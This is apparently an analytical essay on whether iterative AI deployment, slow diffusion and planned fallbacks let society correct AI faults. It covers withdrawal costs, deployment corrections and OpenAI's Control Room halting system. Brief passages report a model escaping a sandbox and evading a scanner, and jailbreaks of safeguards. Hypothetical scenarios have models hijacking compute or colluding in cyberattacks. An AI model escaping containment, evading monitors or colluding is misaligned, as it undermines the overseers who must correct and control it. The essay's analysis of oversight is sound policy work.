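Lessons from one model help with the next only if the two are similar enough. OpenAI says it used to expect AGI to arrive in a single dramatic moment and now expects a series of increasingly useful systems. In *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025), Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, said that iterative deployment works best with frequent releases and minor changes between them. He added that OpenAI's systems might differ significantly from what it had deployed before.

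The AI commentator Mowshowitz argues in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* (2025) that AI progress has already had several plausible discontinuities, including GPT-4 and the reasoning model o1. He worries more about a future one, because new abilities could well stop existing safeguards from working and, at the same time, make their failure far more dangerous.

OpenAI's own data offer a way to test the premise. In November 2026 its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published figures on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. They cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's code, which the company had kept out of training. The measure is log-perplexity, also called loss. For a text divided into N pieces, it is

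log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p(piece i, given the pieces before it)

where p is the probability that the model assigned to the piece that actually came next. Better prediction gives a lower number.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed these figures for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. They found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after a break in the trend in February 2026. At the new rate, an improvement that used to take a year would take a little over seven weeks.

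Faster progress can still be continuous, as OpenAI could reply, but people need time to learn from use. After the long-running model misbehaved, OpenAI had to notice the problem, pause access, write tests, retrain the model, build a monitor and watch the results for weeks. If models improve seven times as fast and this cycle takes as long as before, each lesson will be more out of date by the time anyone can apply it.

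The seven-fold figure is uncertain, however, and may be a poor guide to what models can do. METR's estimate ranges from four to ten times depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Two broad indexes of AI capability show no matching break. Three METR researchers suggest this may be because models also differ in how well they use the text they generate while working on a problem.

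Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's score hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because nearly all the company's progress between them came from later training and reasoning. He also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, but doubts this himself.

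The break may have a mundane explanation. The forum writer gw (2026) thinks, in *gw's Shortform*, that OpenAI fixed a long-standing problem with scaling up pretraining and then got the benefit of two years of ordinary research at once. If so, the rapid fall might not last. But users would still have received several small steps as one large one, which is a difficulty for a method that relies on small steps.

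Measured AI capability has changed pace at other times. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best scores on its index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds no acceleration on a fourth measure, which allows models only five attempts and no outside tools.

Data from real work are more favourable to OpenAI's premise. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections from benchmarks with the tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the projected tasks were 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as those Google observed. If new models affect workplaces this much more slowly, there is more time to learn from each one than the benchmarks imply.

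None of these curves measures whether safeguards still work, which is what matters most here. A particular safeguard can fail suddenly even when capabilities improve gradually. The long-running model kept trying to get past a barrier where earlier models had stopped, and by doing so it defeated a sandbox that had held until then.

### GPT-2 and the burden of proof

OpenAI illustrates its change of mind with GPT-2, a text-generating model from 2019. It initially withheld the full model because it feared misuse. In 2025 it described that decision as an example of the outsized caution that comes from expecting AGI to arrive suddenly. Altman says the worry was "misplaced" in retrospect but led OpenAI to discover iterative deployment.

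Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, worked on the release and disputes this history. As Nolan reports, he says none of the caution came from expecting a sudden leap. He considers the release fully consistent with iterative deployment because OpenAI released GPT-2 in increments and shared what it learned at each one. He also thinks the new account places the burden of proof on people who raise concerns, so that without overwhelming evidence of imminent danger the company can "just keep shipping". He calls this a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI.

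Critics in 2019 wanted OpenAI to publish the whole model immediately, but a developer cannot recall a model that other people have copied. Mowshowitz argues that releasing the model in stages let OpenAI test the danger "while still being able to turn the damn thing off". The test found no serious danger, but nobody knew that beforehand.

This makes GPT-2 an odd example to use against caution. Altman credits it with leading to iterative deployment, yet OpenAI wanted more evidence before taking a step it could not reverse. In its 2025 statement, OpenAI keeps some of this extra caution about irreversible steps, saying that a developer should consider how malicious users might modify a model before sharing its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

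OpenAI has since given partial answers to Brundage. Altman writes that the company will err on the side of caution when it is uncertain and relax constraints as evidence comes in, which puts the burden of proof closer to where Brundage wants it. The company has also begun to let outsiders examine its evidence. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes a pilot in which METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. Outside assessors can correct a company that judges its own models too generously, but that still leaves open whether to presume a model safe when the evidence is inconclusive, as it often will be.

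### Whether society has to be exposed in order to adapt

Some adaptation seems to need exposure to the technology, as Wildavsky's argument implies. Before pupils had chatbots, teachers would have struggled to write sensible rules about using them for homework, and the rules would probably have been about the wrong things.

Other kinds of adaptation can happen before deployment. OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* describes plans to support protective equipment, indoor air cleaning and medical countermeasures, and to help organisations that cannot afford strong cybersecurity. Clean indoor air helps against a dangerous pathogen whether or not the public has used the AI that helped someone design the pathogen. So the premise holds better for habits and rules than for physical defences.

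Releasing AI step by step can also shorten the time it is meant to give people to adapt. Mowshowitz calls the release of ChatGPT a starting gun and says it massively increased AI use and spending and brought OpenAI capital and attention. He thinks OpenAI deploys iteratively mainly because it is good business. In 2025 he also thought it was the right choice for safety, but he considered this a coincidence that might not last.

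### When success makes correction harder

OpenAI hopes to make its mistakes while the stakes are relatively low, though its 2025 statement lists possible harms ranging from those that affect one person to an "irrecoverable loss of human thriving". Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, objects that gradual release may expose the public to harmful capabilities before developers have fully mitigated them. He told Nolan that this was "reckless experimenting on the public". His objection is much weaker against trials that expose only people who have agreed to take part.

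Even a contained trial can have irreversible effects. OpenAI quickly closed the long-running model's submission to the NanoGPT contest, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one by Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model. The leaked idea was harmless and apparently useful, but a leaked password or a method for making a weapon would have been just as impossible to take back.

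Developers usually stack safeguards, so that a failure causes harm only if it gets through all of them. Mowshowitz doubts that the layers are independent, because a model skilled enough to get past one can probably get past most of the others. He would count four layers as perhaps one extra chance to catch a failure. The long-running model is some evidence for this, since the same persistence helped it get out of a sandbox in one case and past a scanner in another.

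The case for learning from use assumes that people can correct mistakes, but each successful release makes this harder by giving users a reason to build more on the system and keep less of their fallback. Mowshowitz expects competition to push people in this direction, with organisations removing humans from a process once the humans no longer contribute to it. Altman hopes that society will "integrate" each level of AI before the next, but this is much the same process, and it makes a system hard to withdraw.

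Suppose that each release teaches engineers enough to cut the chance of a serious hidden defect by a third, but that the cost of withdrawing the system doubles because users depend on it more. The expected cost of having to withdraw it is the chance of a defect multiplied by the cost of withdrawal. Each release therefore multiplies the expected cost by

2/3 × 2 = 4/3

After five releases, the chance of a defect has fallen by 87%, but the expected cost of withdrawal is more than four times what it was at the start. To keep that expected cost from rising, the cost of withdrawal could grow by no more than half with each release. The system's benefits would presumably grow too, so the next release might still be worthwhile. But a developer with an excellent record of finding and fixing faults could be steadily losing the ability to fix the next serious one by withdrawing the system.

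Defenders reasonably reply that fixing a problem seldom requires anyone to give up AI. OpenAI restored access to its long-running model after improving it, and a hospital can install a better sepsis tool without rehiring its night staff. This approach works when a sound replacement is available quickly. It offers much less protection if the replacement has the same defect, or if the harm comes from having abandoned the old way of working.

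### Release to a few users first

Defenders can also point out that a company can deploy iteratively while limiting what it releases and to whom. OpenAI says that if a model's risks become unacceptable relative to its benefits, it may confine the model to restricted environments or trusted users, or release only the tools and technologies the model has developed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) sets out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. The company has also shown that it will stop, by pausing the long-running model and, in September 2026, halting the roll-out of a new model over safety concerns (Science Media Centre, *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*).

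OpenAI's leaders have also accepted that safety research may sometimes have to come first. Altman expects periods when developers and governments will need to solve serious alignment, safety or societal problems "before proceeding further". Pachocki has proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measures. As Kaplan describes the proposal, each company would commit not to cross a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour.

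This criterion judges readiness by safety maturity, which puts OpenAI much closer to supporters of a stricter test than the slogan about deployment aiding safety suggests. Mowshowitz wants something similar. He thinks iterative deployment can be great only if developers use it partly to work out when to stop. The remaining disagreement is about what should trigger the extra caution. Pachocki's limits would depend on how capable a model is, and OpenAI's release restrictions depend on how its risks compare with its benefits. Rostering software like the system in Susan's hospital might never come near a capability limit, however hard it became to remove.

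## The case that AI spreads slowly enough for ordinary correction

A company can release a new AI model overnight, but a hospital that wants to rebuild its night shifts around the model has to change rosters, contracts and training first. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base a general theory of AI on this gap between release and adoption in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI with electricity and the internet and expect its economic effects to take decades. If they are right, regulators, courts, customers and engineers have time to correct AI's faults as they corrected those of earlier technologies, and a special standard for AI that is hard to withdraw would be much less necessary.

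### From invention to diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological change into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns the methods into products. In adoption, a person, team or company decides to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of use, which may require new laws, norms and forms of organisation. Different factors limit the speed of each stage, so rapid progress in invention does not immediately produce equally rapid diffusion.

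Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is electric power, which did little to raise measured productivity for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station. The gains came once factory owners rearranged whole buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Narayanan and Kapoor saw a similar gap with generative AI. By August 2024, 40% of American adults used it, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

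*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, expects AI's effects to be gradual even if capabilities keep improving rapidly. Neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should therefore change anyone's mind about the forecast. Evidence that AI was quickly taking over important work would count against it, but the recent acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining would not.

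### Brakes on dangerous uses

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI spreads most slowly where mistakes do the most damage. They listed about fifty uses of machine learning to make decisions about people based on predictions about their future, such as whether they will commit a crime. Most of these systems use decades-old statistical techniques, partly because engineers struggle to test a complex model for every situation in which it will be used.

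One example is Epic's sepsis tool, which looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of the signs it had learned to use was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

Regulators slow the spread of AI further. The US Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices, and the EU's AI Act sets strict requirements for high-risk uses. Organisations also want to see a system work on minor tasks before they trust it with major ones. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how far companies could expand each round of driving on real roads. Together these limits act as an informal version of a higher safety standard, since the most dangerous uses have to wait for better evidence.

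But hospitals were already using Epic's tool when it performed so badly, which means the checks that slow adoption had not kept it out. Those checks also depend on how much harm a decision could do, so they might not slow the spread of rostering software that is hard to remove.

Institutions that are slow to adopt a technology are also slow to abandon it. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century, despite the enormous cost of failing to modernise. They offer this as an example of slow adoption, but it also shows how long an organisation can keep a system it has good reason to replace. Factories got the full benefit of electricity only after their owners rebuilt them around it, and by then they could hardly have gone back to steam. If AI follows the same path, most of the time available for correcting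 it will come before people depend on it.

### Resilience and human control

Narayanan and Kapoor would use that time to build resilience, the ability to cope with harm when it comes, which Wildavsky also favoured. Like Collingridge, they doubt that regulators can identify most risks before deployment, so they prefer measures that would help no matter what goes wrong. These include early-warning systems, compulsory reporting of harmful incidents, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government.

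They also say that governments "can and must" regulate dangerous new uses as they appear. Their example is the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden market collapse in which automated trading may have played a part. The crash led to new curbs such as circuit breakers, which stop trading when prices move too far.

Narayanan and Kapoor want people to stay in control of AI without approving every action it takes. Someone who has to approve everything usually starts approving without checking, or else a less careful competitor wins the business. They recommend regular audits, monitoring that calls in a human when a system behaves unexpectedly, and strict limits on what the system can access. Engineers can also add fail-safes, which put a malfunctioning system into a safe state, and make its actions reversible.

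They expect companies to want most of this anyway, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo was cautious and did well, while Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit took more risks and failed. Social media is their counterexample, because its harms are difficult to trace to a particular product, companies did not lose business over them, and regulators were slow to act. They expect the same problem with some uses of AI.

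These methods control what a system does, but they don't ensure that people can manage without it. A fail-safe needs a safe state to return to. A stock exchange can safely stop trading for a few minutes, but a hospital group that has cut its night rounds can safely switch the system off only if it still has enough nurses who can spot sepsis unaided.

### The argument in 2026

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson agreed that AI was changing the labour market slowly, but thought its dangers might justify extraordinary government action, such as stopping companies from selling certain products.

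Kapoor and Narayanan replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) that they never relied on slow diffusion in their argument about misuse. A criminal can use AI to attack a power grid without first reorganising a company. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders and on how well society prepares. The slow-diffusion argument therefore doesn't cover misuse, but it still applies to the hospital group, which has to reorganise before it can depend on its sepsis tool.

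They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harms nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. They worry that powers to intervene in this way will grow. Their example is the US government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, which was part of the dispute in which the Pentagon removed the company's Claude models.

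People who argue that AI spreads slowly enough for ordinary correction generally dislike precaution, and a stricter test for AI that is hard to withdraw would be precautionary. But they have less reason to oppose the test than that dislike suggests. By their own criteria, it would be much less extraordinary than a ban on releasing models, because a legislature could pass it in the ordinary way and apply it to the organisations that choose to rely on the AI.

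They also admit that governments have done little to build resilience, and describe the US record as "underwhelming". This is awkward for a position that relies on ordinary correction, because governments may not use the time that slow diffusion gives them.

### Adapting to AI at any speed

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, had already argued for preparing society as well as restricting AI. They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability at a given level of diffusion. They divide the path to harm into five steps: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and wider impact. Rules about which models companies may build or release affect the first two steps, and adaptation affects the other three.

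Suppose a criminal uses AI to write emails that trick a company's staff into giving up their passwords. The company can help avoid the attack by making staff contact details harder to find, and defend itself by training staff to recognise such emails. It can also limit the damage from a successful attack by keeping false documents on its servers to mislead the thief.

Bernardi and colleagues recommend adaptation without assuming, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, that AI will spread slowly. They recommend it partly because they expect advanced AI to reach so many developers that governments can no longer control it at the source. Training GPT-3 in 2020 cost an estimated $4.6 million in computing, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Bernardi and colleagues also see adaptation as a complement to limits on AI, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor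 think that limiting who can have powerful AI usually makes society less resilient.

Someone who expects AI to spread quickly can therefore still accept the case for adaptation. Some adaptation measures would also make AI easier to withdraw. Bernardi and colleagues suggest redundant equipment and rapid repair plans for attacks on critical infrastructure, and these would also serve as a fallback if an AI system failed. But adaptation takes the extent of AI's spread as given, so it cannot help a hospital decide how much to rely on AI in the first place.

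### Adoption in late 2026

Recent figures mostly support the claim that AI is spreading gradually. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Census Bureau data that 25.0% of US establishments use AI, up 0.4 percentage points from the previous reading. But this share is 2.3 points higher than businesses had predicted six months earlier, and in computing and publishing it is above 60%. The Bureau broadened its question in November 2025, so figures from before then are not directly comparable.

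Employee surveys suggest that regular AI use is growing faster than occasional use. The figures below come from Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* for 2025 and Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| US employees who use AI at work | August 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | 10% | 16% |
| A few times a week or more | 23% | 32% |
| A few times a year or more | 45% | 53% |

The share of people who use AI daily grew by 60% in a year, while the share who use it at all grew by 18%. But in May 2026, only 14% of employees in organisations with AI strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done there.

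Company finances show a similar gap between use and effect. *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), found that nearly nine in ten respondents' organisations regularly used AI in at least one function. This is far above the Census figure, partly because about a third of the respondents worked for companies with at least $1 billion in revenue. Only 37% reported any effect on operating profit, about the same as the year before. The few companies that gained most had redesigned their workflows instead of adding AI to existing ones, as the history of electric power would suggest.

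Most organisations probably still employ the people who did the work before AI. McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* (2026) reports that 32% of respondents in 2025 expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce within a year, but 14% reported a reduction in 2026. However, 39% now expect one in the coming year.

### Deep dependence behind modest averages

These surveys measure how widely people use AI, not what would happen if they lost it. Someone who polishes emails with a chatbot every morning counts as a daily user but could stop tomorrow. A nurse who responds to alerts from the hospital's records system may not think of this as using AI. Profit is also an unreliable measure of dependence, because a company can depend completely on a tool that saves no more than it costs.

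Average AI use can be low even when a few functions depend deeply on it. In a hospital group with 5,000 employees, for example, the 100 who handle rostering and overnight monitoring might be unable to do either without AI. If nobody else used AI, the group's rate of daily use would be 2%, well below that of any industry in Gallup's survey, but the group could not operate overnight without the system.

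Actual use of AI is also concentrated. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), a Northeastern University survey, found that 55% of US workers did not use AI regularly. The 9% who said it saved them at least eight hours a week accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. The sample was not random and workers estimated their own savings, but those weaknesses alone are unlikely to explain so large a gap. Saving time with AI does not mean being unable to work without it, though heavy users seem a sensible place to look for dependence.

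Programming is the clearest example of a function where AI has spread much faster than average. In February 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (quoted in Willison, 2026). By the summer, 32% of respondents to a survey by Tinkoff and colleagues said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product because coding agents could build it instead. Respondents in technology and healthcare reported this most often, although the survey included only 47 people who worked in healthcare.

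If a hospital can maintain its software only with the AI agents that wrote it, every department that uses the software depends on AI. A survey might still count only a few programmers as daily AI users.

### Faster adoption and shared models

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that AI could spread too quickly for regulators to intervene in time. In 2025 they had seen no example of this in work where mistakes have serious consequences, but they said the speed of adoption was worth monitoring. Programming now comes close to being an example, at least where the software controls something important. Tinkoff and colleagues report that the share of large companies using AI agents at scale in at least one function rose from 27% to 40% in a year. Whether adoption is too fast also depends on how long defects take to surface.

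In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their claims about barriers to AI's effects will be much harder to defend once AI agents can do the work needed to transform whole fields. They are developing tests to give early warning of this.

Shared models are another difficulty. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that when many products rely on one model, an attacker can exploit the same weakness in all of them, as computer worms did with Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. They use this to argue against restricting powerful AI to a few companies, but the same vulnerability can arise if customers prefer the same supplier.

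Slow adoption offers little protection against faults in later updates when many users rely on the same model. Fifty hospitals might take ten years to adopt tools built on one model, but once they had, the supplier could update it for all of them in a day. A fault in that update would reach every hospital at once.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend more competition, including from models that anyone can download, and several regulators instead of one. They concede that these measures could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, so they advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course. Changing course would cause little disruption in offices that use AI to tidy up emails, but far more in functions that cannot run without it. Adoption surveys do not yet identify those functions.

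## The case for keeping withdrawal cheap instead of raising the safety bar

A hospital group that cannot operate overnight without AI became dependent on it through its own decisions. It could, at some expense, have kept its night rounds and continued teaching new nurses to spot sepsis without AI. Some people therefore want policy to focus on the decisions that make organisations dependent, and to leave the safety standard for the AI as it is. Organisations could then rely on AI heavily, as long as they kept the ability to stop using it.

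In the worked example, as the cost of withdrawal rose, the highest chance of a defect that an operator should accept fell. Supporters of a stricter test take that cost as given and demand stronger evidence of safety. The alternative is to spend money on lowering the cost, much as Collingridge advised. But this would not reduce the harm a defective system does before anyone finds the defect.

### Restricting a model without removing it

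O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) set out an early version of this approach in *Deployment corrections*, a paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They expect some dangers to get past any testing before release and others to arise later, when users connect a model to new tools or find better ways to prompt it. They therefore argue that developers should be able to make "deployment corrections", which restrict a model after its release. The table gives examples of each kind of correction and some of the preparation it needs.

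| Correction | Examples | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Block people who misuse the model, or keep access only for approved customers | Ways to identify users, including those who reach the model through another company's product |
| Limit frequency | Cap the number of prompts per hour | A list of essential customers to exempt |
| Limit capabilities | Filter dangerous output, or stop the model from setting itself new tasks | Automatic monitoring that acts before harmful output reaches the user |
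| Limit uses | Ban high-stakes applications, or offer a narrower version of the model | Knowledge of what customers use the model for |
| Shut down | Take the model off the market, or cut its power | Authority to act quickly, and fallbacks for customers who could come to harm |

In one invented scenario, a company raises the hourly limit on prompts users can send its model. Users build agents that can work for long stretches, and a political group uses some of them to destabilise a small country. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services. In another, attackers trick a model into explaining how to make an airborne form of rabies. The company considers keeping approved customers connected, but the attackers could break into those customers' accounts, so it withdraws the model completely.

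Much of the work comes before an emergency, when the developer has to decide which events should trigger a correction, which responses should be automatic and who may order the rest. In a third scenario, a model hijacks other users' requests to get more computing power. It is five in the morning and the chief executive is asleep, but the response plan lets the head of the security team shut the model down without asking anyone.

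### Customers who depend on the model

Shutting down a model is much easier before other companies have built on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific text, after three days. O'Brien and colleagues point out that few products depended on either model by then, and they worry that developers will be less willing to withdraw a model that many products depend on. A shutdown could break customers' software, drive those customers to a less cautious competitor and, in some industries, lead to deaths.

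*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a much larger withdrawal, which Anthropic carried out in June 2026. The US government ordered the company to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages, ending on July 1, after training a filter to block the method of bypassing safeguards that had prompted the order. A developer can evidently withdraw a leading model at very short notice and restore it within three weeks. But Fable 5 had been public for only three days, which gave a hospital, for example, little time to cut its night staff in reliance on it. Withdrawing a model after three years of use would be much harder.

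To make such withdrawals bearable, O'Brien and his colleagues want developers to agree on fallbacks with customers in advance, especially where an interruption could be dangerous. The customer might switch to an earlier model, to software without AI or to human operators. Contracts would allow the developer to restrict the model and require the customer to maintain the fallback. They would also relax any guarantee of continuous service, so the developer would be under less pressure to bring back a dangerous model. O'Brien and his colleagues accept that some customers would neglect their fallbacks anyway.

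They do not offer this as a substitute for safety before release. They call prevention "the best cure" and fear that competition will lead companies to test less and count on correcting problems later. In some areas, such as decisions to launch nuclear weapons, they think it may be wiser to limit AI's role from the start than to plan a fallback. Supporters of a stricter test take a similar view of AI that is hard to withdraw.

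### Models that anyone can download

Deployment corrections work only while the developer controls access to the model. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, or a thief leaks them, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy and remove its filters. O'Brien and his colleagues see some hope in cloud companies, which host most large-scale uses of AI and could help trace a harmful use and shut it off. But these companies could do little about a copy on somebody's own machines.

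Publishing a model's weights can still help individual customers. A hospital that runs its own copy of a sepsis model won't lose it if the supplier goes bankrupt, raises its prices or receives a government order. It can also keep the old version running while it tests a new one. But publishing the weights can also leave nobody able to recall a dangerous model from every hospital.

### Safe fallback rules

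One proposal would turn the advice about fallbacks into a legal duty. For each high-stakes use of a widely deployed AI system, the supplier would need a tested plan for taking the system offline without badly disrupting the work. Rules that require hospitals to have backup power are a precedent.

Suppose a company uses an AI model to watch for cyberattacks, and the supplier receives credible reports that copies of the model are colluding to launch one. The supplier would immediately make a switch it had practised with the company, sending the company's requests to an older, weaker model that it trusts more, with the prompts rewritten for that model. The company would put human security experts on call until the supplier had fixed the problem.

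A useful test would have to show that the older model responds and does this customer's work well enough, that the customer's software accepts its answers, and that the supplier has enough computing capacity for every customer to switch to it on the same day. The human experts would need practice too.

The rule addresses a market failure. Suppliers and their customers receive most of the profit from keeping a system running, while much of the damage from a catastrophe would fall on other people. In the two-period example with a 20% chance of a defect, suppose that exit is impossible without a fallback and free with one. If the system is defective, the fallback avoids the second period's loss of 40, so on average it is worth

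0.2 × 40 = 8

An operator that bears only a quarter of the loss would value the fallback at 2. If the fallback costs 5 to maintain, society gains 3 overall from having it, but the operator loses 3 by paying for it and, left to itself, will stop maintaining it.

The proposal puts the duty on suppliers but leaves open who should pay. A supplier can keep an older model available for all its customers at once, probably for much less than they would pay to arrange it separately. Only the hospital group can keep its night nurses in practice, and it would presumably have to pay for this itself or negotiate a lower price for the AI.

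O'Brien and his colleagues also discuss the cost of an actual shutdown. Developers could compensate customers with refunds or credits, and could pool their own losses in a mutual fund like those shipowners use, with rules to stop members from taking advantage of it. These measures would give a developer less reason to leave a dangerous model running. They would not cover the cost of the nurses in years when nothing goes wrong, which may well be the larger expense.

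### Working tools for keeping a way out

An organisation first has to find out what it depends on. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) offers a method for financial companies. A company's AI system can be accurate, fair and well documented, and the company may still be unable to operate without it. Shelby recommends listing every AI component behind each important service, including those inside purchased products, then assessing how much the service needs each one and what could replace it. Another model might do the work, or the service might continue in a reduced form without AI. If neither is possible, Shelby calls the dependency "irreducible", and if the service is also critical, the company's board should know about it.

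An organisation can make an AI model easier to withdraw by being ready to switch to another supplier's model. Engineers can put a layer of software between the organisation's programs and the model, so that they can change the model without rewriting every program. They also need to avoid features that only one supplier offers, and to keep testing a second supplier's model on the organisation's own work. However, the software layer can't make two models behave alike. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) points out that people develop habits around a particular model that may not carry over to a substitute that performs the same functions. It cites research on the closure of Soulmate AI, a companion service. Some users experienced the closure as a death, and a second supplier would have been little help to them.

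The old and new systems can do the same work in parallel, for a time or permanently, while staff compare the results. Shelby imagines a bank that replaces its rule-based software for monitoring payments with a machine-learning model. If the bank scraps the rules, it has nothing to go back to, so Shelby suggests keeping a set of rules and maintaining it. Criminals change their methods, so rules that nobody updates will catch less each year.

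Running both systems can also reveal faults. An AI model may keep answering promptly while its answers get worse, and a monitor that checks only whether the system is running will miss the decline. If the model's outputs increasingly differed from those of the old rules, staff would have a reason to investigate. Shelby wants companies to decide in advance how inaccurate a model may become before they treat it as having failed.

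In a rehearsed switch-off, staff turn the AI off at a planned time and do the work without it. The hospital group could start with one ward on one night, with extra nurses present and the sepsis tool running silently. It could then compare the cases the nurses caught with those the tool caught, and count how many more nurses the ward needed. Later drills could cover a whole hospital and leave out the extra nurses. Starting small is sensible because a badly prepared drill could harm patients.

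An exit plan records who may order a withdrawal, which programs to switch first, how to recover the organisation's data, and the conditions for bringing the AI back. Some financial regulators already require such plans. Suppliers help when a withdrawal is planned. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI, Amazon and Google document procedures for retiring old models, with advance notice to customers. In an emergency, though, there may be no notice. According to an Axios headline that Perez cites, Anthropic had 90 minutes to take down Fable 5.

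### Hurricane forecasting

The US National Hurricane Center relies on AI but could still do without it. According to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), the center began using AI models in its operations in June 2025. In 2026 it added Google DeepMind's model to some of the tools that combine several predictions of a storm's path and strength. It still uses conventional models, including ones that use the laws of physics to calculate how the atmosphere will move. Human specialists decide which models best fit each storm, blend those models' predictions, and look at live data from aircraft and satellites.

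Withdrawal would make forecasts worse, but by a tolerable amount. On average, DeepMind's three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, so the center might lose about a day of useful warning if it lost every AI model. It should lose less if only DeepMind's were withdrawn, because it also has AI models from European and American weather agencies.

The loss would be much greater for some storms. Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, reports that when Hurricane Isaias formed in October 2026, conventional models at first predicted it would head for southeastern Louisiana. DeepMind's model correctly predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start. A forecasting center that had fallen back on the older models that week might have first warned the wrong state.

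Weather forecasting is a nearly ideal example for people who want to keep AI easy to withdraw, since forecasters use the older models every day and the fallback has no chance to decay. But forecasting is an unusually favourable case. Forecasters learn within days which model was right about a storm, and they can run several models at once without one interfering with another. The older models are also useful for building AI, because they produced the baseline on which developers trained the AI models. By contrast, a hospital group that trusts its sepsis tool has fewer reasons to keep paying for the night rounds it would fall back on.

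### Stopping the output and keeping the service

OpenAI's *Control Room* (November 2026) describes a system that tracks jobs across the company's research computers and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) that monitoring software sends Control Room the identifier of a suspicious job. The next time the job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and blocks the request if it doesn't. If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the software blocks every request.

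This is a good design for research, where the worst result of a false alarm is usually a lost experiment. It could be dangerous for a hospital that depends on the output, because a fault in the control system would cut off every ward at once. OpenAI has separate procedures for taking its public services offline. In either case, the speed of the halt doesn't show how long customers would need to resume their work. If the hospital group needs six months to recruit and train night nurses, stopping the output in 35 minutes instead of 35 seconds makes almost no difference to it.

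*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends independent fallbacks, retained expertise and tested transitions to make an interruption less disruptive. Lawmakers have mostly focused on ensuring that AI can be shut down. According to Perez, SB 1047, a vetoed California bill, was the first proposal to take into account the harm that a shutdown can cause. It would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure.

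Stopping an AI agent also doesn't undo what it has already done. Perez notes that by then it may have sent messages, placed orders or changed records. The hospital's fallback therefore needs a way to find and check the agent's recent work, as well as people to take over from it.

### Fallbacks that exist only on paper

Shelby argues that human oversight, which companies routinely name as their protection against AI failure, protects them only if the people are there, still know the work and practise it often enough. Otherwise Shelby calls the fallback "fictional", even if it appears in the company's records. How fast people lose such skills is an empirical question, but a hospital group that has never run a drill has no good way of knowing whether its nurses still have them.

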